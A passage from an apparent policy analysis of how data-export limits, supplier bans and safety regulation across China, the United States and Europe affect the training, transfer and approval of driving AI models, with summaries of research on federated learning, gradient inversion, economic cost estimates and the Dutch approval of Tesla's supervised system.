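| Yutong in Europe | Germany, according to Yutong | Not public | Not public | European limits on personal data | Customers' security worries |
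| Ford's Nautilus in the United States | Not public | Not public | Ford, in the United States | None, after the department's August answer | Tariffs, political pressure |
| Volvo in the United States | Not public | Not public | Not public | US rule, because of its owner | Not public |
| Polestar in the United States | Not public | Not public | Not public | US rule, because of its owner | Already focused on Europe |
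| Waymo in the United States | Not public | Not public | Waymo | None yet for its Chinese-built vans | Cost and supply of vehicles |
| Chinese robotaxi companies | Not public | Not public | The companies themselves | US rule, because of their nationality | Gulf demand, earlier permit problems |

Most of the gaps are in the two columns that matter most for AI, which cover where companies train their models and who can open the footage. Companies announce factories and partnerships because investors want to hear about them, but they have little reason to publish this information.

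### Who still uses one model

Tesla is the carmaker most likely to use a single model everywhere outside China. In August 2026 customers could subscribe to supervised FSD in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and five European countries. People drive on the left in Australia and New Zealand, and road signs vary widely across the full list. Tesla can still sell one product in all these places, which weakens the argument that Chinese traffic alone would require a separate one.

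A shared product name doesn't prove that cars run the same model weights. Tesla could send a different version to each region and call them all FSD. It could also use the same weights everywhere and sell the system in China as Tesla Assisted Driving. The name was changed there because of what regulators wanted customers to hear, so the change doesn't show whether the software is different.

Chinese developers may also be keeping a common code base as they expand. Momenta, for example, agreed with Uber in 2025 to test automated cars in Munich, and writing an entirely new system for that would make little sense. Chinese law leaves some room for this through its exception for preinstalled algorithms. A version retrained in Germany on German footage would have separate weights even if nearly all the code stayed the same.

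Someone with cars from two countries could in principle compare their weight files. Identical files would show that the cars run the same model in that release. Different files would be harder to interpret, because a small adjustment for local signs and a complete retraining both change the weights. An investigator would need the training records to tell which had happened, and for a car sold in China, some of those records may be important data.

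## What experiments show about training without moving data

If Chinese footage can't leave China, a developer can try using a model trained elsewhere to drive there, train a model on the footage in China and export only the weights, or use simulated scenes. Researchers have measured how well each approach works, though mostly on small public datasets that contain nothing from China. They have also tested whether someone could reconstruct training images from what a model's developers share. If someone could, keeping the footage in China would do little to protect it.

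### How much a model loses abroad

The best-known early test is *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), by Wang, Chen and colleagues. They trained two detectors, programs that find cars in lidar scans, on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. One dataset came from around Karlsruhe, Germany, three from American cities, and one from Boston and Singapore. A detection counted only if the box the detector drew around a car closely matched the true box in size and position. On the easiest cars in Waymo's American dataset, one detector scored 85.3 out of 100 when trained on Waymo's own data and 11.9 when trained on the German data.

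Most of this loss came from differences in car size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while Germany's was a four-metre Volkswagen Golf. The German-trained detector found many American cars but drew boxes of the wrong size around them. When the researchers substituted the correct sizes, its score rose to 77.1.

The researchers also tried two fixes that a company could use. Resizing the cars in the German training scans to the American average, then training further on those scans, raised the score to 53.3. Training further on just ten labelled American scenes raised it to 70.9. The first fix needs no American scans, because average car sizes are available from sales records.

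These detectors only locate cars, and the datasets were recorded with different lidar sensors as well as in different countries. *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) avoided mixing datasets by using recordings from Bosch's own test vehicles in Stuttgart and in Sunnyvale, California. Its model predicts where other road users will be six seconds later. The table shows the average distance between the best of the model's six predictions and the true position.

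| Training data | Error in Stuttgart | Error in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 0.71 m | 0.58 m |
| Stuttgart only | 0.71 m | 0.71 m |
| Sunnyvale only | 1.78 m | 0.71 m |

The German model did as well in California as the model trained there. The Californian model did badly in Germany, but its training set was smaller and contained more highway driving, so the country may not be the reason. Combining the data reduced the error in Sunnyvale by 18% and made almost no difference in Stuttgart. If this holds more generally, pooling helps a carmaker most in the countries where it has the least data.

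Planning the car's own path seems to transfer less well. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained only in Boston. Its paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, but 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. This is a hard test because cars in Singapore drive on the left. Letting the model adjust itself while driving, without labelled local data, recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy.

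Some of that loss may come from driving on unfamiliar streets rather than in another country. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, point out that standard driving benchmarks often test a model on streets it has already seen. In one benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes are within four metres of a training scene. The researchers retrained the planner from the Singapore test on both Boston and Singapore, but kept the test streets out of its training data. Its average error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%, although the test stayed within those two cities. A planner's score at home can therefore be too high, which exaggerates how much its performance drops abroad.

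Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from a four-city training set. Two planners lost about 11 points out of 100 in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Two of those other cities, Boston and Las Vegas, are also American, so data from the same country didn't prevent the loss. But *Driving on Memory* (2026), by Löwens, Funke and Condurache, reports no loss in the same experiment with a different planner. Its benchmark included scenes redrawn by computer from new viewpoints, whereas Poh and colleagues used only recordings of real drives. It is not yet clear whether the planner or the type of scene explains the disagreement.

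In the test closest to the Chinese case, *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text on 200,000 samples from China, then tested it in Europe, Japan and South Korea, the United States and a group of other countries. The model described scenes well everywhere but scored only 12 or 13 out of 100 for choosing the right driving action. A version trained on a worldwide sample scored about 30 on a worldwide test.

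The researchers conclude that planning suffers most from a change of region. Their results only partly support this, because the Chinese-trained model's total planning score abroad was between 57 and 63, higher than the worldwide version's 51. The tests used different scenes, and the paper gives no score for the Chinese-trained model in China, so the model's loss in performance abroad can't be calculated.

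### How much local data restores

The most detailed public figures on real cars come from Wayve, a British developer that wants to sell its driving model to carmakers. The model initially drove worse in the United States than in Britain. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, 100 hours of American data improved performance fivefold, and a further 400 hours led to a 40-fold improvement. Collecting the 500 hours took eight weeks. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that by then the model was approaching its British performance.

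These are a company's figures about its own product, and a 40-fold improvement means little unless we know how bad the starting point was. If the figures are roughly right, a foreign developer that removed sensitive scenes and got the surveying approvals might be able to adapt its model within China's 2,000-hour limit, since 500 hours is a quarter of that. But with four cameras per car, 500 hours would reach the limit if the authorities counted each camera separately.

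Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together improved the model in every region more than local data alone did. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment. Its model scores how surprising each driving scenario is, and a lower score on unfamiliar data means the model generalises better. The average score was 0.228 after training on 63,000 scenarios from a mix of two datasets from different cities, 0.273 after training on 63,000 from one of the datasets alone, and 0.264 after training on 200,000 from the other alone. The mix therefore did better than a single dataset about three times its size. However, the score does not measure driving skill, and all the test scenes came from Miami and Austin.

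*Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that Wayve drove one model in 90 cities on three continents in 2025 without retraining it. This is good evidence that a model can operate in places absent from its training data. It doesn't show how much better the model would have driven with local data, an improvement that an export limit could prevent.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data held in several places without bringing the data together. In its basic form it works like this:

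1. A central server sends the same starting model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own footage, which changes the weights.
3. Each site sends its new weights to the server and keeps the footage.
4. The server combines the weights into one model and sends it out for another round.

The usual way to combine them is a weighted average, in which sites with more data count for more:

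$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the value of a weight after training at site *k*, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of clips at that site, and *n* is the total number of clips. Suppose three sites have 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 clips, and training has set one particular weight to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The combined value is:

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35$$

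The server does the same calculation for every weight in the model. A simple average would have been 0.5, but the result is closer to the largest site's value because that site counts for more. If the smallest site were the only one in a country that drives on the left, its footage would count for just a tenth of the average.

Averaging can also fail because two networks can learn to drive equally well but organise what they have learned differently, so that the same weight has a different function in each. Averaging them may produce a network that can't drive at all. Frequent rounds of averaging help because no site's model has time to move far from the others.

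In *FedE2E*, Lian and López (2026) measured this in a driving simulator. They trained models on data from four simulated towns, with 72,000 to 126,000 samples per town, and tested them on 220 routes. The driving score measures route completion, minus penalties for violations and collisions.

| How the model learned | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Pooled data from all four towns | 63.3 |
| FedE2E, five rounds | 60.4 |
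| Weighted averaging, five rounds | 58.5 |
| FedE2E, one round | 55.9 |
| Best model trained in a single town | 50.0 |
| Weighted averaging, one round | 7.1 |

After one round of averaging, the model completed only about 8% of the average route. After five rounds, it was less than five points behind pooled training and had gained about two thirds of pooling's advantage over the best single town. FedProx, another established method, did not recover as well and still scored only 26.9 after five rounds.

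In the first round of FedE2E, the researchers' own method, the server trains a new model to reproduce how the uploaded models represent a scene, instead of averaging them. It can do this after a single upload, but it needs its own driving data, which in this experiment came from one of the four towns. A global carmaker could use footage from its home country.

I would not read the three-point gap as an estimate for China and the United States. The simulated towns share sensors and physics, and every site trained the same type of network. Even the model trained on pooled data successfully completed only 29% of the routes, so it drives much worse than the systems companies sell.

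*Sense4FL* (2025), a study of federated object detection, found that the choice of vehicles and their routes also strongly affects what the shared model learns. If a carmaker left out every car that had passed a government office, the training data would contain fewer scenes from town centres.

*Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks* (2026) describes a federated model that forecasts epidemics in Portugal, mainland China and Macau. Its developers exchanged only model parameters and considered this compliant with the laws of all three places. The project is evidence that federated learning works for forecasting across these borders, but the underlying data were already public, so it doesn't show that a regulator would accept the technique for restricted street footage.

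### Synthetic data and public video

A developer could also avoid moving real footage by generating artificial scenes. The results are encouraging when the artificial scenes add something to real ones. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), researchers inserted new objects into real scenes and found that adding less than 2% synthetic data made a model better at recognising its surroundings. Generating new images of the existing layouts did not help. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that synthetic data also improves planning, especially when there is little real data. Its smaller training set contained recordings of 200 real scenes. A foreign carmaker allowed to export only a small sample from China would also have little real data to train on.

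Simulation can also replace recordings of local human drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) starts with a model that has learned from people driving in Boston. The model then practises in a simulation of Singapore, where it also controls the other cars. It then achieved a much better combination of success and realism in Singapore than a model that had practised only on simulated Boston streets. However, the method requires a map of the new city, and China's surveying rules restrict such maps. A developer could therefore avoid China's restrictions on footage but not those on maps.

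At least one model trained in a simulator has run in real cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a driver-assistance model that learned to steer in a simulator built from recordings of human driving. The simulator generates the images the car's cameras would capture after each action, so the model can learn from its own mistakes. Training a model to control speed in the same way was still future work.

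All of these methods start from real scenes, recordings or maps, so they are better evidence for adding synthetic scenes to local data than for doing without local data. They also don't show the loss relative to pooled training as clearly as Lian and López's experiment does.

Public video, which Tesla used for China, is another substitute. *ScenePilot-4K* shows that developers can estimate a car's movements from such video, which doesn't record them directly. Its 3,847 hours of video come from YouTube and Bilibili and cover 63 countries and regions, including every Chinese province. Software reconstructs the car's path from how the view changes between frames. The reconstructed path is less precise than a carmaker's own logs, and the videos people choose to post may contain few of the rare situations engineers look for.

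### What the benchmarks leave out

The datasets in these experiments are very small by commercial standards. The widely used nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, less than six hours in total. *ReDrive* (2026) lists nuPlan at about 1,200 hours, only 120 of which include the full sensor data, and Nvidia's collection from 25 countries at about 1,700 hours. Tesla's fleet drives 1,700 hours roughly every 33 seconds, although it uploads only a small part of what its cameras capture.

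The loss abroad could be larger or smaller for a commercial model. A model trained on millions of varied clips may lose less than one trained in a single city, because its training data probably includes scenes similar to most foreign roads. But once a model handles ordinary driving well, its remaining mistakes are rare ones, and a fleet is particularly useful for collecting examples of those. An export limit might then barely change the average score while leaving the model worse at unusual Chinese intersections. Benchmarks with a few thousand test scenes would probably miss this.

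Many of the tests also replay recorded drives, so a planner's mistake doesn't change what happens next. In the Singapore test, a "collision" means that the planned path, which no car actually drove, would have crossed another object. On the road, a small error can put the car in a position that wasn't in the model's training data.

In other respects, federated learning is easier for a company than for the researchers, because a company can use the same cameras and the same network in every country. It would still need enough computing power at each site to train a full model, and American chip controls make that harder in China. No carmaker appears to have publicly reported training the same commercial model with and without its Chinese footage. That comparison would show much more directly how much the export limit harms the model's performance.

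### What updates and weights reveal

Federated learning protects footage only if nobody can reconstruct it from the shared model updates. Reconstruction is possible in principle because each update depends on the images that produced it. An attacker can search for an image that would produce the same update. Earlier researchers recovered high-resolution pictures this way, but often with simplified networks or idealised training conditions.

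Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested networks closer to those in use, under conditions that favoured the attacker, including updates based on a single image and knowledge of the image's labels. The attacker recovered nothing recognisable from three object detectors during normal training, but did recover a faint outline from one of them, YOLOv8-nano, when the researchers changed a setting to one that its developers don't normally use for training. Of five modern image classifiers, only one allowed the attacker to recover a partial image with recognisable structure.

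This is reassuring about ordinary commercial partners but less so about governments, because the study assumes that the server follows the rules and only analyzes what it receives. It excludes servers that secretly alter the model to make it leak more, and attackers who use a second AI model trained on similar images. An intelligence service might do both, and street images for training such a model are easy to find. Earlier work using that kind of prior knowledge recovered images from networks similar to some that resisted attack in this study. Most of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, so they have an interest in showing that the technique is safe.

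A finished model is a different case, because its weights reflect very many images and no single image contributes much. It may still retain information about places. Poh and colleagues had two planners draw the road layout around the car, including the 65% of the map that was hidden from its sensors. When the training set included recordings of the area, one planner scored 0.65 for hidden roads and 0.66 for visible ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A version that had not trained in the same areas scored 0.48 for hidden roads and 0.54 for visible ones.

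The planners had therefore stored some local geography in their weights. The researchers had trained them to draw maps, but even when they removed that part of the training, the planners still drove better in places where they had been trained. For a government that worries about mapping, this stored geography matters more than whether someone can recover a photograph. The experiment does not show that someone with only the weights could produce a map, because the planners also received sensor data from each place. It is also unclear whether a model trained on a whole country would retain as much detail about individual streets as one trained on four cities.

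### Where the law looks at something else

Better technical protection would help most where legal requirements depend on what the shared file reveals. In Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the privacy regulator concluded that someone might be able to recover sensitive information from the model's weights, and the project was not extended. Convincing evidence that this was impractical could have changed the regulator's assessment. The Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to such techniques, provided that developers assess the risks properly.

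The same evidence is less likely to be enough under Chinese law, because weights and data derived from footage can themselves count as important data. A developer could prove that no image was recoverable and still need approval on competitiveness grounds. Federated learning would also send parameters out of China after every round. In the simulated towns, five rounds gave much better results than one, so a company would want approval for a continuing exchange, not just a single file.

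The American rule sets no minimum share for Chinese involvement, so a model made by averaging weights from several sites, including a Shanghai subsidiary, would probably be illegal in American automated cars without a specific authorisation. This would apply even if the Chinese site had contributed only a tenth of the clips and no footage had ever crossed the border.

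## What economic studies estimate

Economists have estimated what data restrictions cost whole economies and ordinary firms, and the US government has estimated the cost of its connected-vehicle rule. None of these estimates isolates the cost to driving AI, and experiments on driving models don't measure financial costs.

### How a trade model turns a rule into a percentage

The broadest estimates come from OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the World Trade Organization. It sorts national rules on sending data abroad into four categories: no rules, two kinds of safeguards under which data can still flow, and approval case by case. It then estimates what would happen if countries moved from one category to another:

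1. The economists compare countries' exports with their scores on an OECD index of barriers to digital trade. This gives the amount of trade that goes missing when barriers are higher.
2. They convert the missing trade into an equivalent charge at the border. For machinery and transport equipment, replacing safeguards with case-by-case approval works like an extra charge of 5.53%, or about $1,660 on a $30,000 car.
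3. They adjust demand for trust, because customers may buy more from foreign companies if they think the law protects their data.
4. They put both changes into a computer model of the world economy. When exporting costs more, the least productive exporters give up, buyers switch to other countries and parts suppliers lose orders. The model recalculates prices and output until supply matches demand again, and the difference from the starting point is the estimate.

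| Scenario | Change in world exports | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All countries abolish their data-flow rules | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Countries with no rules or case-by-case approval adopt safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Two rival blocs require case-by-case approval for data sent to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| All countries require case-by-case approval for all data exports | −8.45% | −4.53% |
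| All countries require local storage and ban data exports in finance, telecoms and computer services | −0.95% | −0.56% |

The decimals make these results look more certain than they are. The index also covers other barriers to digital trade, and the economists assume that a point of data restriction does as much damage as a point of any other barrier. The sector estimates are also odd. Food exports appear almost twice as sensitive to data rules as machinery and transport equipment, while computer equipment appears the least sensitive of the 14 sectors. The index may therefore reflect something besides data rules.

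The figures for trust come from an online questionnaire that 85 businesses completed in 2022. On average, they expected open safeguards to raise their data-management costs by 9.5% and their sales by 13.5%, but about a third didn't know what the costs or benefits would be. The finding that abolishing all rules would shrink the world economy depends on these answers. In that scenario trade costs fall by 2.31%, and GDP drops only because customers' willingness to pay falls by 3.35%.

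The text is also inconsistent in places. Its summary puts the GDP loss from rival blocs at more than 1%, but the detailed results give 0.94%. It reports losses of 6% to 11% across the world's regions if all countries required case-by-case approval, which can't be right if the global loss is 4.53%. OECD/WTO present the exercise as a guide to how the effects of data rules spread and how large they are relative to each other, not as a measurement of current rules, and it is safer to use it that way.

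The two-bloc scenario is the closest to the dispute between the United States and China, but it covers all kinds of data, including payroll records and hotel bookings. It also measures only the effect of additional restrictions. A country that already requires case-by-case approval adds no restrictions in this scenario, so if the model classifies China that way, the baseline already includes the cost of China's existing rules. The model doesn't cover the American connected-vehicle rule, which bars suppliers rather than restricting data transfers.

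### What firms did after Europe's privacy law

Firm-level evidence avoids many of these assumptions, because economists can observe what companies did after a real law took effect. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to study the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came into force in May 2018. The records cover tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021 and show how much data each firm stored and how much computing it did each month. (One of the researchers works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services.)

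The researchers compared EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries, before and after the law. Two years after it took effect, the EU firms stored 25.7% less data and did 15.4% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Because these declines are relative, the EU firms' storage may still have grown. If American firms had doubled their storage, for example, a relative decline of 25.7% would mean that EU firms had increased theirs by about 49%.

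To turn these changes into costs, the researchers estimated how easily firms can replace data with computing. In their model, the ratio between the two depends on their prices:

$$\frac{D}{C} \propto \left(\frac{p_C}{p_D}\right)^{\sigma}$$

*D* is the amount of data, *C* is the amount of computing, and *p<sub>D</sub>* and *p<sub>C</sub>* are their prices. The exponent σ measures how readily firms substitute between data and computing. The researchers estimated it at 0.32 in manufacturing and 0.44 in software, both low values, which means most firms need the two together. For example, the law made data 15.3% more expensive for manufacturers, but with σ at 0.32 this would reduce the data they use per unit of computing by only about 4.5%.

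On average, the law had the same effect as a 22.4% increase in the cost of data. Firms spend much more on computing than on data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 3.9%. Total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, which adds up to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries. These production cost estimates are rough and rely partly on other researchers' figures. The fall in data storage is better supported, because it was similar when Demirer and colleagues excluded firms that use several cloud providers and when they looked only at start-ups.

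The 0.08% figure for manufacturers would be a poor guide to what a data rule costs a company that trains driving models, even if that company is a carmaker. The figure is low because the average manufacturer spends little on data. The same percentage increase in the price of data would raise total costs much more for a developer whose product depends on millions of video clips. The low values of σ also suggest that such a developer could not easily make up for missing footage with more computing, as Tesla tried to do with simulation. But the estimates of σ come from general business use of the cloud, so they may not hold for training AI.

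### Why a privacy law is an imperfect guide

The GDPR makes personal data more expensive to hold, and a firm can respond by holding less. China's export limits let a carmaker hold any amount of footage as long as it stays in China. Carmakers would probably respond by duplicating servers and staff, which would increase their storage and computing. A researcher who measured only storage and computing might conclude that the restriction had done no harm.

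A ban on suppliers resembles the GDPR even less. The GDPR works like a tax that firms can pay, but Polestar can't pay to keep selling new cars in the United States. The ban also benefits some companies by removing their competitors, so adding up the excluded suppliers' losses would overstate the cost to the whole industry. Customers might still face higher prices or fewer choices because of the lost competition.

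The sample is also a problem because it excludes multinational companies, which most need to move driving data between countries. Demirer and colleagues left them out to separate firms affected by the law from firms that weren't. The study also omits the benefits of privacy and effects on innovation. The effects on innovation could matter more to an AI developer than its storage bill.

### Where companies develop AI

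The OECD/WTO report cites one study that deals with AI directly. Sun and Trefler (2023) found that adopting AI increases the number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect is only half as large in countries with strong restrictions on cross-border data flows. This suggests that data rules reduce the reach of AI products abroad. It doesn't show that companies moved AI development, since a company could keep training in its home country and have fewer foreign users.

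Demirer and colleagues could see which data centres the firms in their sample used, but their main estimates concern how much the firms stored and computed. None of these studies isolates the effect of data rules on where companies train AI models. To do that, researchers would have to separate the effect of data rules from the effects of chip controls and ordinary commercial reasons for choosing a site. The location of Tesla's Shanghai training centre, for instance, could reflect any of these.

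### Official estimates for the American restrictions

The Commerce Department estimated that its connected-vehicle rule would cost $160 million to $250 million a year in 2023 dollars, according to a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office (*Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2025). If Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, that is $10 to $16 per vehicle. The department also said the rule could disrupt supply chains and make American carmakers less competitive abroad.

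The department seems to have been unsure of even this modest range. It formally determined that the rule would cost the private sector less than $100 million in any one year, in 1995 dollars. That limit is close to $200 million in 2023 dollars, which is inside the department's range, so both can be right only if the true cost is in the lower part of the range.

Some uncertainty in the estimates was unavoidable. One car may have hundreds of suppliers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025, final rule), and a carmaker that doesn't know how much Chinese code it uses can't reliably estimate the cost of replacing it. Companies and other commenters had also warned of effects that would take years to appear, including harm to American innovation and to health and safety, according to the bureau's 2024 proposal.

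The rule has changed since the department made its estimate. *The On-Ramp* (Venable, 2026) describes a registry of approved suppliers that the bureau created on 18 June 2026. A supplier with Chinese or Russian ties can apply to have a product approved by showing that it has dealt with the security risks. If the bureau approves the product, carmakers and hardware importers may use it despite the ban. This could lower costs considerably, because one approval could serve many carmakers. The savings would depend on how many suppliers the bureau approves.

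The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reviewed the Senate version of the stricter Connected Vehicle Security Act. According to EconoTimes, it found that the bill would impose a mandate on private companies but could not determine the cost. The bill's scope was also unsettled when the Senate committee approved it in July. Members were still debating how it should treat battery components and how closely it should follow the Commerce rule, according to Venable.

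### Pricing a small chance of severe harm

The Commerce Department described the benefits of its rule as better protection from foreign adversaries and a lower chance of a catastrophic attack, but GAO's summary gives no dollar value for them. In the final rule, the department states that the reduced risk justifies the cost of excluding Chinese-owned carmakers, without giving a supporting calculation at that point.

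A simple calculation shows what such a claim requires. Let *p* be the chance of a serious attack in a given year without the ban, *L* the damage it would do, and *r* the share of the risk that the ban removes. The ban's expected benefit exceeds its yearly cost *C* if:

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

The table shows how likely an attack would have to be for the ban to pay for itself, assuming the ban removes half the risk. It uses the department's cost range and three hypothetical amounts of damage.

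| Damage from one attack | Yearly chance needed if the ban costs $160 million | Yearly chance needed if it costs $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3.2% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.32% | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.032% | 0.05% |

Past experience can't show which of these chances is realistic, because ten years without an attack would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance were 5% or 0.5%. The probability of ten such years would be 60% in the first case and 95% in the second. The calculation also treats every year alike, whereas sabotage by a government is much more likely during a war. The cost of spying is no easier to estimate, because nobody outside an intelligence service knows what it would do with the data.

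Assuming a large enough disaster can justify almost any cost, which is a problem for advocates of the ban because the same reasoning would support banning many other foreign products. Advocates also need to show that the ban removes more risk than cheaper measures would. Suppose safeguards such as delaying and checking updates would remove 80% of the risk and a ban would remove 90%. The ban's added benefit is then only 10 percentage points. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage and the ban costs $250 million a year more than the safeguards, the yearly chance of an attack without either measure would have to be at least 2.5% for the ban to be worth the extra cost.

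At $10 to $16 per vehicle, the ban could be worthwhile even if a government is very unlikely to use a carmaker's access to disable cars abroad. The lack of any publicly documented attack of this kind is therefore not enough to show that the ban isn't worthwhile. Critics have a stronger case if the true cost is well above the official estimate, for example because the ban delays driver-assistance features that would have prevented crashes. The commenters' warning about health and safety suggests such a cost, but they did not estimate how many crashes or deaths might be involved.

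## What vehicle safety regulators can inspect across borders

China's export limits apply to safety evidence as well as training data. The footage that would help a carmaker improve a driving model is often the footage an investigator needs after a crash. To judge driving AI, a regulator needs:

- a car to test on tracks and public roads;
- the developer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to sell;
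- the exact software version in a given car;
- logs and footage from crashes and near misses;
- the history of updates, which shows when a fault appeared and whether a fix worked;
- the power to order a recall or have a feature switched off.

Some of this evidence is useful only in combination. To reproduce a failure, an engineer has to run the car's version of the model on the sensor recording from the crash, so the model's weights and the recording must be in the same place.

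### Approval before or after sale

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Those standards include no general test of how well an AI model drives, so NHTSA relies heavily on evidence from cars already on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report serious crashes in which driver assistance or an automated driving system was active at or just before impact. It can also demand documents and order recalls.

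Before selling a vehicle in Europe, a manufacturer must get its design approved by one national authority, and other countries normally accept that approval. A 1958 UN agreement extends this mutual recognition to Japan, Britain and many other countries. The European Union adopts UN regulations made under the agreement either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules, according to the European Commission (2025).

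China also approves models before sale, but it assesses them itself and, like the United States, is not part of the 1958 agreement. Its industry ministry approves new models, and the State Administration for Market Regulation supervises recalls.

| What the regulator needs | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test access | Can test cars after they go on sale | Tests before approval | Tests before approval |
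| Safety case | No general duty to submit one | Part of the new UN rules for automated driving | National rule based on the UN draft |
| Software and updates | Can demand records in an investigation | Approval authority checks updates that affect the approval | Makers file certain updates with the authorities |
| Crash evidence | Mandatory crash reports | Reports to the approval authority | Police and regulators can obtain it locally |
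| Recall | NHTSA can order one | National authorities can order one | The market regulator can order one |

### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life and must show that their simulations are credible. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must monitor and report on its performance after sale, and every car must store safety-relevant data for inspectors.

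The rules rely less on fixed tests than earlier vehicle regulations did. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the rules' central idea. Safety cases suit neural networks, which can pass any fixed list of tests and still fail in a situation nobody anticipated. But the results of a safety case are harder to share, because a second regulator can easily rerun a braking test but needs the underlying evidence to judge a long argument.

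The forum adopted two legal instruments. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. It belongs to the 1958 agreement, so it provides for type approval and mutual recognition. The other instrument, a Global Technical Regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Countries that vote for such a regulation have to start considering whether to adopt it into national law, but they don't have to accept each other's approvals.

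The UN body behind the rules says they will prevent "fragmented national approaches". The rules may standardize the form of the evidence, so that a developer could use much of the same safety case in Brussels, Washington and Beijing. But each government would still decide for itself, and national versions of the rules may differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a drafting session in January at which China's representative said its rule was based on the UN draft but had additional and more detailed provisions, and the American representative said her government would seek public comment on the draft.

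When the Swiss representative asked whether the draft regulation's provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to a country that accepts another's approval, the British representative replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A country that relies on a foreign approval can still act under its own laws if a car proves dangerous. But the regulation gives the main inspecting role to the authority that granted the approval, so mutual recognition concentrates access to evidence there, even among countries that trust each other.

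No. 185 probably can't take effect before about January 2027, because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, which is hard to reconcile with that period. According to a May document on GlobalAutoRegs, drafters still had to work on system updates, monitoring in use and a review of the mutual-recognition provisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

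The new rules cover Level 3 and above. Most driving AI on sale today is driver assistance, which other regulations govern.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving system on 10 April 2026. No rule like China's limits on data exports prevents RDW from sending its evidence to Finland or Sweden, so the case shows how much regulators share when data-security law does not stop them.

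RDW had far more access than any outsider. It tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It also compared Tesla's records of 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistics.

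That check mattered because Tesla's public safety figures were unreliable. According to Just Auto, Reuters found flaws in several comparisons behind the claim that the system was up to ten times safer than human drivers, and reported that Tesla had given the disputed figures to some European regulators. RDW says it did not rely only on the manufacturer's information, and its general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." But RDW has not published the data or analysis behind its decision, explaining that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive material.

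After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. Some weeks later it said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is only about 600 kilometres per car. At roughly the Dutch rate of five road deaths per billion kilometres, human drivers would be expected to cause 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres. The record could therefore reveal a common and obvious fault, but it can't show whether the system makes fatal crashes rarer.

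#### What the other countries saw

Tesla needed an exemption because its system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in more situations than existing rules allow. The rules were also written for systems with separate driving functions, but in Tesla's system one network handles most of the driving. For EU-wide approval, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, must vote in favour. Any country may accept the Dutch approval before the vote.

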